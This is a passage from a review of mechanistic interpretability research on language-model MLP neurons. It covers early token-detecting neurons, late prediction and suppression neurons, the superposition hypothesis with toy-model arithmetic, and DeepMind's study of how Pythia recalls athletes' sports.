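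The most common universal neurons responded to a single word or part of a word, and most of these were in the first two layers. Some responded differently to a word fragment depending on whether it started a word, fell in the middle of one, or stood alone. Neurons for 18 of the 26 letters fired most on the letter itself and somewhat less on tokens that begin with it. The researchers conclude that the token embeddings don't hold all the information the model needs about a token, and that the first neurons extend them. Neurons that respond to the previous token, for instance to whether it contained a comma, were most common in layers 4 to 6 of the 24-layer model.

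Both studies also found neurons that respond to a token's position in the text, regardless of what the token is. In the smallest OPT model, ten neurons in the second layer each cover certain ranges of positions. Together they cover every position, and all ten are needed to do so. Voita and colleagues take this as evidence against a popular view that goes back to Geva and colleagues, who described each neuron as a memory with a key and a value. In this view, the input weights are the key, which matches a pattern in the text, and the output weights are the value, which favors the words likely to come next. A position neuron's key doesn't match a pattern in the text, and its output weights don't seem to favor any meaningful set of words.

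### Where meaning takes over

In the Wikipedia model, semantic patterns became more common than shallow ones at layer 10. A neuron in layer 13 responded to passages that end partway through a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Another, in layer 16, responded to passages about television shows, even though the passages had no particular words in common. The change was gradual, and some neurons combined both kinds of pattern, such as one in layer 6 that responded to "base" and "bases" in passages about the military.

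Many of the universal neurons in GPT-2 responded to topics and settings, such as medical writing and places in Canada, Japan or Latin America. Neurons for grammar, such as plurals, negation and verb forms, were spread through the whole network, so they don't clearly fit the three-part pattern.

Voita and colleagues found a sharper change at about the halfway point. In the first half of the OPT models, many neurons were "dead", meaning they never activated in more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of neurons were dead. The second half had no dead neurons. The researchers suggest that words and short phrases are few enough for some to have their own neurons and leave others unused, but that there are far too many finer shades of meaning for this. They add that a dead neuron might respond to something too rare to occur in their sample,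 which would fit the same explanation.

The findings above concern the inputs neurons respond to, and their outputs follow a different pattern. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) took ten neurons from every layer of the Wikipedia model and of the 12-layer GPT-2. They had annotators look for concepts among the 30 tokens whose scores each neuron's output weights raised most. One neuron in GPT-2 raised "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". A concept had to cover at least four of the 30 tokens, and 55 percent of the top tokens in the Wikipedia model and 37 percent in GPT-2 belonged to one.

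Annotators can find patterns in noise, so the researchers also included random vectors, which gave 23 and 16 percent. The difference was larger for concepts based on meaning, which covered 25 percent of GPT-2's top tokens but 4 percent of those from random vectors. The concepts appeared at every depth, including the first layers. An early neuron can therefore respond to a shallow pattern and still have an effect related to meaning, as the "weather" neuron does.

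### Late neurons and the next token

If late neurons produce output, their output weights should match the words that come next. Geva and colleagues tested this in 2020. For each neuron in the Wikipedia model, they took the word its output weights raised most and checked whether that word followed the passage that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the share of matches rose quickly, to 3.5 percent. That is nearly nine thousand times the rate expected by chance, since the vocabulary has about 270,000 words, but the simplest version of the memory view still fits few neurons, even late ones. One of the closest fits was a neuron in layer 15 that favored "each" and fired on passages such as "when bees and wasps resemble". The next word was "each" after 68 percent of the 50 passages that activated it most.

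Neurons in late layers more often raise or lower the logits of a whole set of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons whose output weights strongly affect a few logits and leave most nearly unchanged. Some raised the logits of numbers between 1700 and 2050, mostly years, and others lowered the logits of every token that contains an opening parenthesis. Neurons that raise a set, which the researchers call prediction neurons, became steadily more common from about the middle of the network. In the last few layers, neurons that lower a set suddenly outnumbered them. The pattern was nearly identical in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and much the same in five Pythia models.

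Neurons that lower the logits of a set of tokens tend to fire when the next token actually belongs to that set. A neuron that lowers the logits of years, for example, is more active just before a year. The researchers suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they keep the model from giving years too much probability. Geva and colleagues concluded in 2022 that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens. Gurnee and colleagues revised this to say that late layers both promote and suppress tokens.

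Some late neurons don't favor any tokens. One in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has large output weights that barely affect the logits directly. It makes the final vector longer, and the model rescales that vector before the unembedding, so everything else in it shrinks. Fixing the neuron at high values made the probabilities more even but hardly changed the ranking of the correct token. A catalog of neurons based only on the tokens they promote would have missed this one.

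The studies agree that late neurons deal with output but emphasize different functions. The "nappies" neuron helps to spell one word, while other neurons adjust the odds of a whole class of tokens, such as years, often together with several neurons that do nearly the same thing.

### Deleting and swapping layers

The evidence so far comes mostly from correlations and from reading weights. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead intervened on eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, either deleting one layer or swapping two neighboring layers. Without any retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy on the next token. But deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, and in some models swapping the last two layers was about as bad. Both changes did little harm in the middle layers, and swapping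 did less than deleting, so some of what these layers do doesn't seem to depend on their order.

From these results and others, the researchers proposed four stages.

1. Detokenization combines nearby tokens into words and names. Attention heads in the early layers give most of their attention to the last few tokens, which fits this.
2. Feature engineering builds up meaning. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to judge whether two sentences use a word such as "bank" in the same sense. It was most accurate in the middle layers. If they applied the unembedding at that depth, though, the resulting predictions were still very uncertain.
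3. Prediction ensembling turns these features into candidate next tokens, from about the midpoint on. Prediction neurons become more common until about 85 percent of the way through the model.
4. Residual sharpening adjusts the final probabilities, mostly in the last tenth of the layers, where suppressing neurons are most common.

"Ensembling" means many imprecise neurons working together. To test for it, the team tried to predict from individual neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons did about as well as the model. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and better than the model's own average.

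The four stages match the earlier three-part pattern, except that the late part is split in two. They are only indirect evidence about MLP layers, because each deletion removed a whole block, including attention. The first block may therefore be essential because of its attention heads, its MLP neurons or both. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal MLP neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models and then ablated them. Those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output, which suggests that the first MLP layer is part of why the first block is essential.

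### Boundaries and newer models

The studies place their boundaries at different depths, partly because they measured different things.

| Models | What changes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | Neurons for single tokens become less common | After the first 2 of 24 layers |
| OPT | Patterns in the position neurons shift | About a third of the way through |
| OPT | Dead neurons disappear | About halfway |
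| 16-layer Wikipedia model | Semantic patterns overtake shallow ones | Layer 10 |
| 16-layer Wikipedia model | Output weights start to match the next word | Layer 11 |
| GPT-2 medium, Pythia | Prediction neurons become common | About halfway |
| 16 models in five families | Prediction neurons peak | About 85 percent of the way |

Most of these models are old, and many have neurons without gates, though the last row is an exception. A 2025 version of the study by Lad and colleagues added Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, which have gated MLP layers, and the count of prediction neurons rose and fell in the same way. The largest model had only 6.9 billion parameters. Results from other recent models support the late half of the pattern. Avrahamy and colleagues found that, as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained, output weights that strongly affect a few tokens developed early and became concentrated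 in the middle and final layers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into features, on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. Before layers 15 to 17, few features related to the upcoming word. Their number grew from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24.

The early stage seems to be shorter in newer models. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) examined how twelve models join word pieces into words. This took one to five layers in models that encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, as most recent ones do, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. GPT-2 and OPT are of the second kind, so studies of them may overstate the length of the early stage in current models.

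The pattern is less orderly in the middle layers. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) identified the 1,000 neurons in Llama 3 most selective for each of several personality traits. These neurons clustered in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, but those selective for agreeableness were already abundant in the first layers. The paper attributes this to training that rewards a cooperative tone. Another possible explanation is that agreeable text contains telltale words, which early neurons could detect without representing anything as abstract as a trait.

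Relative depth isn't a reliable guide either. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) traced how three models solve math word problems. The first step, separating the problem from its story, ended a little over a quarter of the way through Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B, but almost halfway through Qwen 2.5 14B. The calculation itself took up half of Llama's layers and less than a quarter of the layers in the other two. These steps may not coincide with changes in the kinds of neurons, but the differences make it risky to assume that a boundary found in one model holds in another. Smaller design choices can matter too. Unlike the other OPT models, the one with 350 million parameters rescales the stream after each layer instead of before, and it had no dead neurons.

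### How many neurons the pattern describes

The share of neurons with a clear meaning ranges from all of them to almost none, depending on the test. The annotators of the Wikipedia model found at least one pattern for every neuron they examined, but the average was 3.6 patterns per neuron, and between 20 and 35 percent of the top passages fit no pattern. The strict test found 5,351 token detectors in OPT's largest model, which has more than 35,000 neurons in each layer. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) were universal. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and about 4 percent in GPT-2 small.

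A neuron could have a clear meaning in one copy of a model and no match in another, so universality and having a clear meaning are different properties. But universal neurons also activate differently from the others. A universal neuron is off most of the time and occasionally fires strongly, as we would expect of a neuron that responds to one uncommon thing. The activations of the other neurons, measured before the activation function, mostly form a bell curve, which a sum of many small unrelated influences tends to produce.

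Even the clear cases may be less simple than they look. Many universal neurons had near duplicates, including 105 that responded to the marker at the start of a text, but very few had identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that such neurons share a common feature but each also responds to its own set of rarer ones.

Even with a complete list of the neurons' meanings, researchers would still have to work out the layer's output. In the Wikipedia model, a typical passage activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. Geva and colleagues found that in at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top-scoring token differed from the top-scoring token of every individual neuron in it.

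## The view that layers hold more features than neurons

The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is that the layer has to represent more features than it has neurons. Text contains an enormous number of features that help to predict the next token, including every well-known name and stock phrase. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that language models have learned facts about several of its own authors, who presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one of them would almost never activate. According to the superposition hypothesis, features share neurons. Each feature has a direction that involves several neurons, and the directions overlap.

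### Three features in two dimensions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through a case where two numbers are enough to store three features. Each feature has its own arrow of length 1 in the plane, and the three arrows start at the same point, 120 degrees apart. The stored vector is the sum of the active features' arrows. A feature is read back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow and applying a ReLU. An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

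| Active features | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, we recover it exactly, because the ReLU removes the negative readings. When two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active.

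How much this matters depends on how often the features are active together. Suppose each is active 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. When A is active, the chance that B or C is active too is 1 − 0.99², or about 2 percent, so A is read correctly about 98 percent of the time it is active. If we instead give A and B an axis each and drop C, C is wrong every time it is active. The average total squared error over the three features is 0.01 if we drop C and about 0.00015 if all three share. If each feature were active half the time, dropping C would be better.

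All of this depends on the ReLU, because the best linear readout of the three arrows does no better than dropping a feature. Shi and colleagues show the same thing with two features that point in opposite directions along a single axis. A linear readout explains only half the variance of each, however rare they are, but with a ReLU the share approaches 100 percent as they become rarer. A linear test for a feature can therefore give a poor score even though the feature is there and a later layer could use it.

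### Room for a million directions

Three vectors in a plane can't all be nearly at right angles to each other, but high-dimensional space has much more room. Lawrence Chan (2024) explains in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* that the number of directions nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that picking them at random is usually enough. For example, we could fill each vector with +1s and −1s by coin flips and then scale it to length 1. An MLP layer in Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, has 8,192 neurons. If we made a million such vectors with one entry per neuron, almost certainly no two would have a dot product larger than 0.1 in absolute value.

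Small overlaps add up, though. If 100 other features are active, their combined interference with a given feature is typically around √(100/8192), or 0.11, which is easy to tell apart from a signal of 1. If 8,000 are active, the interference is about as large as the signal. A layer can therefore have very many features as long as few are active at once, a condition called sparsity. Text seems to meet this condition, since almost every name or phrase appears in very few sentences.

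### What trained toy models did

A scheme can work on paper without training ever finding it. To see whether it does, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to squeeze a list of n features, x, into m numbers and then reconstruct it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each column of W is the direction assigned to one feature. The researchers used synthetic data in which each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Errors on more important features counted for more. Because they had made up the features, the researchers could see exactly how the model represented each one, which nobody can do in a language model.

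When features were always active, the networks stored only the most important ones, one per dimension, at right angles to each other. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, starting with the less important ones. The extra features first appeared in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and then in more complex arrangements. With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 percent of the time, the directions formed a regular pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

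The researchers also measured what share of a dimension each feature received. When all the directions have length 1, the share is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of feature i, and the sum runs over all the other features. For the three arrows, this is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, as expected when three features share two dimensions. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at particular fractions, including two thirds for triangles, a half for opposite pairs and two fifths for pentagons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) uses an equivalent quantity called capacity. The features' capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so training has to divide a limited total among them.

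Features that often occurred together ended up at right angles when there was room, while features that rarely or never did tended to share dimensions. If language models behave similarly, the features on a neuron should often look unrelated, because unrelated features seldom occur together.

In another experiment, the researchers applied a ReLU to the m stored numbers as well, which turned them into neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and at intermediate levels of rarity the same network contained both kinds. In a related network, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, so it would look monosemantic to anyone who examined only the passages that activated it most.

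The networks had a few hundred features at most, all of them invented, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but they are much less sure about the geometry.

### Why early layers should be the hardest

If this view is right, superposition should be worst where a layer has to recognize many features that almost never occur together. Early layers do this when they turn tokens into words, names and phrases, since a layer with a few thousand neurons must recognize many thousands of them. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) say that GPT-3 probably stores facts about more people than it has neurons. Most of these people's names are at least two tokens long, so they can't be looked up in the token embeddings.

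Phrases are also unusually easy to pack together, because two different phrases of the same length can't end at the same token. If a text has just reached the end of "social security", it can't also have reached the end of "prime factors". Gurnee and colleagues separate two kinds of interference. One occurs when A is active and B isn't, and the layer has to distinguish them. A threshold can usually do this, since A's own signal is stronger than its overlap with B. The other occurs when both are active, as in the second row of the table, and is much harder to correct. If two independent features are each active with probability p, both are active with probability p², so this second kind quickly becomes rare as p falls, and it never occurs between phrases of the same length.

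A phrase is also either present or absent, so the layer doesn't have to distinguish a faint signal from interference. In toy models, yes-or-no features packed far more tightly than features that varied in strength, which rarely packed more than five to every two dimensions.

A feature such as "this text is French" is a better candidate for a neuron of its own. It is important for prediction, and it is active for whole passages, alongside the features for every phrase in them. The model may also have to build it up from many small clues, so that it comes in degrees. The hypothesis therefore predicts polysemantic neurons in early layers and cleaner ones later, which would explain why Anthropic's researchers found the first MLP layer so hard to interpret.

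### Shared neurons in Pythia

Gurnee and colleagues tested this on seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether a feature is present. They limited each probe to at most k neurons, since a probe that can use every neuron in the layer gives little information about where the feature is. Setting k = 1 identifies the single neuron that best indicates the feature, and increasing k shows how much other neurons improve the prediction.

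Trying every possible group of neurons would take too long, so they began with the neurons whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the feature. From these, they either discarded the least useful neurons step by step or, for small k, used an optimization method that can prove it has found the best group. They probed for more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and people's occupations.

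To study early layers, researchers chose 21 compound words, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure", whose meaning differs from that of their separate words. For each one, they collected 2,000 snippets of text ending in the full phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different first word. A neuron that responded only to "social" or only to "security" could not distinguish "social security" from all the other snippets.

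Many individual neurons passed this test almost perfectly, and the researchers could have reported a "social security" neuron if they had not also checked a much wider range of text. On that text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words that begin with "Schönhe", so looking only at the passages that activated it most would have been misleading.

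The researchers then added up the activations of three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security". Each neuron also responded to other things, sometimes more strongly, but these mostly differed from neuron to neuron. Only "social security" made all three fire together, so the total separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Suppose each neuron responds to a random 1 percent of phrases. All three would then respond to only one phrase in a million. A layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion groups of three, so even if most of these groups overlap too much to be useful, many remain.

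They give similar examples for all 21 compound words, from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B. Layers are numbered from 0, and no neuron in layer 0 can recognize a phrase. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives information about only the current token.

The weights provided separate evidence. Suppose a neuron's total is 1 for the right phrase and 0.5 for one that interferes. A plain ReLU leaves both totals unchanged. If we multiply the input weights by 4 and add a bias of −3, the right phrase still gives 4 − 3 = 1, but the other gives 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A layer that filters out interference this way should have large input weights and strongly negative biases. The toy networks with the pentagon showed a milder version of this pattern. In all seven Pythia models, the researchers found the pattern mainly in the early layers, and concluded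 that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the others.

This fingerprint is weak evidence on its own, because a neuron that recognized only one phrase would also need a negative bias, as the AND gate for "Michael Jordan" does. Researchers also can't look for it in the many newer models whose MLP layers have no biases. The activations are better evidence because they show individual neurons that respond to many phrases and small groups of neurons that together identify a single phrase.

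### Context neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seem to respond to a single feature of a whole passage, such as whether it is French text, code in the programming language Go, or a US patent document. These context neurons help distinguish different uses of the same token. For instance, many programming languages use "return", but one neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B fires on it only in Go.

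Ablation supported this reading. When the researchers set a context neuron to zero, predictions got worse in the matching context and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 percent in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest, which has about 524,000. Larger models may therefore spread the same job over more neurons.

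The researchers don't claim that these neurons are monosemantic. The French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire in code comments. These neurons might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary size. The study does show a difference in degree. When the researchers looked at more text, the neurons for compound words were obviously polysemantic, but the context neurons were not.

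### Storing features and computing them

The three arrows and most of the toy networks only show how existing features can be stored. An MLP layer also has to compute new ones. The stream may carry "social" and "security" as separate features, but it doesn't contain "social security" until some layer combines them. Computing new features is harder in superposition, because the activation function acts on a mixture of features and can create further interference.

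Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute value of each input. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each input takes two neurons if inputs don't share them, so 40 neurons can handle 20 inputs. A network with 40 neurons and 100 sparse inputs learned to approximate the absolute value for more inputs than it had neurons.

For phrases, the relevant operation is AND. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes how a single MLP layer can compute the AND of every pair of m yes-or-no features when only a few are active at a time. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons, but the paper's construction needs fewer because pairs share neurons.

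1. Connect each neuron to a random selection of the features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. It then fires if at least two of its features are active.
2. To read off "A and B", average the activations of all neurons that have both A and B in their selection.
3. If A and B are both active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. Otherwise, a neuron outputs something only if other active features happen to be in its selection. This is rare when few features are active, and averaging makes the error smaller still.

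The number of neurons needed to compute the AND of every pair of m input features grows roughly as m^(2/3), even if the inputs are themselves in superposition, compared with m² for one neuron per pair. A wide enough layer with random weights provably already contains all these ANDs in a form that a later layer could read. Training might therefore only have to make use of combinations present from the start.

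The formula is only rough because it leaves out logarithmic factors, which can be large. In the simpler case where every input has its own axis, the proof uses on the order of (log m)⁸ neurons. Taken at face value, that is more than one neuron per pair until m reaches about ten thousand. The theorem describes how the number of neurons grows with m, but it doesn't guarantee that a layer of any particular size can use fewer neurons than pairs.

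There is also an upper limit. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features of this kind. The proof counts the bits needed to specify which pairs the network should combine. This takes a list with one entry per AND, and each entry takes on the order of log n bits. The network has to store the list in its weights. If it has about n² weights with a fixed number of bits each, the list can have at most about n²/log n entries. They also give a construction that comes close to the limit.

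For 8,192 neurons, n²/log n is several million, up to a constant factor. That is far more than one feature per neuron, but far fewer than the number of directions available for storing features, which grows exponentially with n. A layer can compute fewer features than it can store because computing a feature uses up weights, while storing one takes only a direction.

Adler and Shavit report that small networks trained in the usual way learned a technique that their construction also uses, in which each AND has its own random group of neurons. But the construction rests on strict assumptions. Features are exactly on or off, the basic version allows only two active inputs, and the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of active inputs. A language model may have many more active at once. At the word "security", for example, the residual stream may carry information about the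 previous word, the topic, the grammar and the language. The theory shows that a layer can in principle recognize many more phrases than it has neurons, which makes the Pythia findings easier to believe, but it doesn't show how any trained language model does this.

### Other reasons a neuron can look mixed

If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic even when there are no more features than neurons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The features are still at right angles, so rotating them back separates them perfectly. Under superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own neuron, because there are more features than neurons. A method that separates rotated features could therefore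 fail completely on superposed ones.

The activation function in an MLP layer favors features that line up with neurons, but training may still reach a good solution that mixes them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing individual neurons with random mixtures of neurons. The best 50 neurons in a layer predicted the compound words better than the best 50 mixtures, so the features are not at arbitrary angles to the neurons.

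Chan describes a case in which the researcher is looking for the wrong features. A small network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}$$

and approximating the two squares with a few ReLU neurons. Each neuron then responds to both x and y, and looks polysemantic to someone who varies one number at a time. But there are only two quantities and four neurons, so the network has no need for superposition. It works with the sum and the difference, and those would be the features to look for.

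*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that features can also end up sharing a neuron by accident, even when there are plenty of neurons. The random starting weights tie some pairs of features to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the connection. If we assigned 1,000 features at random to 8,192 neurons, about 60 pairs would share a neuron, even though seven out of eight neurons would be free.

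Some neurons may seem polysemantic only because words have several meanings. A neuron that responds to the word "bank" will fire in texts about money and in texts about rivers, so a test based on concepts counts two features even though the neuron is responding to one word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises this problem with the measurements and argues that earlier work had not checked whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. The problem is likely to be greatest in early layers, where many neurons respond to particular tokens.

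Ambiguous words can't explain the "social security" neurons, whose phrases share no words or meanings. Accidental sharing could explain some of them, and it can occur alongside superposition. Chan had no concrete demonstration of any of the alternatives in a real model, and thought superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers see.

### Counting the features

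To prove that a layer uses superposition, researchers would have to identify more features in it than it has neurons. The Pythia study identified features for 21 compound words in layers of 8,192 neurons. To argue that layers hold many more features, Gurnee and colleagues point to how much models evidently know, such as the names of millions of people.

But a model can represent more things than it has features. As they point out, a model could represent a living female soccer player with three neurons that each respond to only one of these properties, and reuse those neurons for other people. A probe restricted to one neuron would then do badly on this category while a probe with three did well, which we would also expect from superposition. The model still has to recognize each name, however. "Michael" followed by "Jordan" has to trigger something that "Michael" followed by "Duncan" doesn't,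 and this is the strongest reason to think that early layers need more features than they have neurons.

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from language models, but this doesn't establish how many features the models use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, list this work as evidence for superposition, though they add that such methods can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for how interpretable the features are don't separate trained models from random ones. Barez and colleagues conclude that in large language models superposition is still "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

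This view assumes that there are features to count. Chan notes that a network can also memorize data in something like a hash table, a dense code in which no direction means anything by itself. The known constructions of such codes need weights so large or so small that training is unlikely to produce them. But Chan considers a milder version possible, especially when a network has to memorize large amounts of data with no pattern.

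## The view that early layers are lookup tables with little inside to read

If an early layer memorizes names in something like a hash table, even a complete list of its features might not explain it, because the steps between a name and a fact might not correspond to any concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain, down to single neurons, how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays, but gave up after six or seven person-months (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023, *Fact Finding*). The team's best guess is that the early MLP layers are "just a look-up table with no structure to interpret".

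The team had set out to study superposition. They chose facts because a model can always use more of them, so training should pack them tightly. They chose facts about people because a single token rarely identifies anyone. For example, "Adam Smith" shares a token with both "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith", but the three men have little else in common.

### Cutting the model down to five MLP layers

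The researchers used Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model that could do the task well for many athletes. Each prompt ended with a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", after a similar example about golf. From several thousand players of baseball, basketball and American football, they kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. They then removed or simplified one part of the model after another and checked how often the model still gave the correct sport the highest probability of the three.

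The model read the sport from the last token of the name in large part through one attention head in layer 16, L16H20. When Google DeepMind replaced everything from that layer on with a fixed linear readout, made by multiplying the head's weights by the unembedding, accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. The text before the name mattered little, and so did the attention heads from layer 2 onward (the numbering starts at 0). With neither, accuracy was up to 94 percent if the readout came late enough, and 85 percent if it came right after layer 6.

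For names of exactly two tokens, the beginning of the model could be simplified too, because the first two layers do little more than add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. These vectors differ by position, so "Duncan" has one vector as a first name and another as a surname. That left the researchers with only a network of five MLP layers to explain, numbered 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons. Its input is the sum of the two vectors, and the readout from its output picks the right sport 86 percent of the time.

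Nanda and colleagues call the output a multi-token embedding. In effect, the five layers extend the embedding table with entries for whole names, each formed at the name's last token. Simple linear readouts can recover attributes such as the sport from these entries. The researchers think models form most of them in the first 10 to 20 percent of their layers.

Their evidence covers one model and one kind of fact, but later work on other models fits it. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports two important sites in every language model tested, one in the early layers at the tokens that name the entity and another in the middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. According to *Relation Before Entity* (2026), information about the entity is available at its tokens from the earliest layers but starts to control the output only in much later layers. Busigin and Pinter found that early MLP layers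 also combine the pieces of ordinary words, though they did not test names.

### Why one neuron cannot recognize two players

A standard neuron can't fire on the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also firing on Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, who are made up.

Write $f_M$ and $f_T$ for the vectors of the first names Michael and Tim, and $s_J$ and $s_D$ for those of the surnames Jordan and Duncan. The neuron has input weights w and bias b, and it fires when its total is above zero. Whatever the weights are,

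$$[w\cdot(f_M+s_J)+b]+[w\cdot(f_T+s_D)+b]=[w\cdot(f_M+s_D)+b]+[w\cdot(f_T+s_J)+b]$$

because both sides contain the same four vectors and the same two biases. If the neuron fires on both real players, the left side is positive. The right side must then be positive too, so at least one of its two totals is above zero, and the neuron also fires on at least one made-up name.

The activation function doesn't help, because it comes after the names have been added up. The AND gate for Michael Jordan avoids the problem only because it detects a single player. A layer could have one such neuron per athlete, or its neurons could fire on some wrong names while other neurons cancel the errors. The layer could also change how the names are represented before detecting them.

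The proof holds for Pythia, whose neurons have no gates, but not for the gated neurons in most current models. For example, a gated neuron could multiply is_Michael + is_Duncan by is_Jordan + is_Tim, where first names count only in the first-name position and surnames only in the surname position.

| Name | First reading | Second reading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
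| Tim Duncan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Each reading alone fires on a made-up name, as the proof shows it must. But the two readings fire on different names, so their product is zero for both names.

### Single-step detokenization

The simplest hypothesis Google DeepMind considered was that each of many neurons computes an AND directly on the tokens of an athlete's name, then writes everything the model has memorized about that athlete. The hypothesis allows for superposition, since one neuron could serve several athletes. The team deliberately stated it in a strong form that experiments could refute.

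If every neuron works directly on the name, the five MLP layers should not depend on each other's output. The researchers tested this by cutting the path between each pair of layers. For example, they gave MLP 4 the average output of MLP 2 instead of its actual output, and left the rest of the model unchanged. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut paths from MLP 2. This rules out only the simplest version of the hypothesis. MLP 2 might change every name in the same fixed way, such as by doubling the surname's vector. Later layers would then depend on that change, and cutting the path would reduce performance even if MLP 2 looked nothing up.

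The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person, because they write all the facts together. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, including his college's state, his shirt number and his role in *Space Jam*. They set each neuron in the five layers to its average value, one at a time, and recorded how much this changed the log-probability of each correct answer. The effects on different facts had very low correlations across neurons, except for a moderate correlation between his draft year and the year of an Olympics he played in, perhaps because both answers are years. The test covers only one athlete, and other neurons may compensate when one is changed.

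The result also complicates a popular picture of factual recall. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, illustrates it with one neuron that recognizes Michael Jordan and whose output weights add both "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Beckmann calls this an idealization but argues that superposition does not undermine it, since a direction spread over many neurons still has a definite output when multiplied by the output weights. That is true, but the output weights apply after the activation function, so they don't explain how the layer recognized the name. In Pythia, there seems to be no single trigger for all the facts.

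The last test measured where the AND happens. For a neuron's value a, the researchers defined the nonlinear excess, which for Michael Jordan is

$$a(\text{Michael Jordan})-a(\text{other Jordans})-a(\text{other Michaels})+a(\text{neither name})$$

with averages over many names in the last three terms. If the value is just a contribution from the first name plus one from the surname, the excess is zero. The AND gate from earlier has totals of 1, 0, 0 and −1, so its excess before the ReLU is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. After the ReLU the values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the excess is 1. All of it comes from the activation function.

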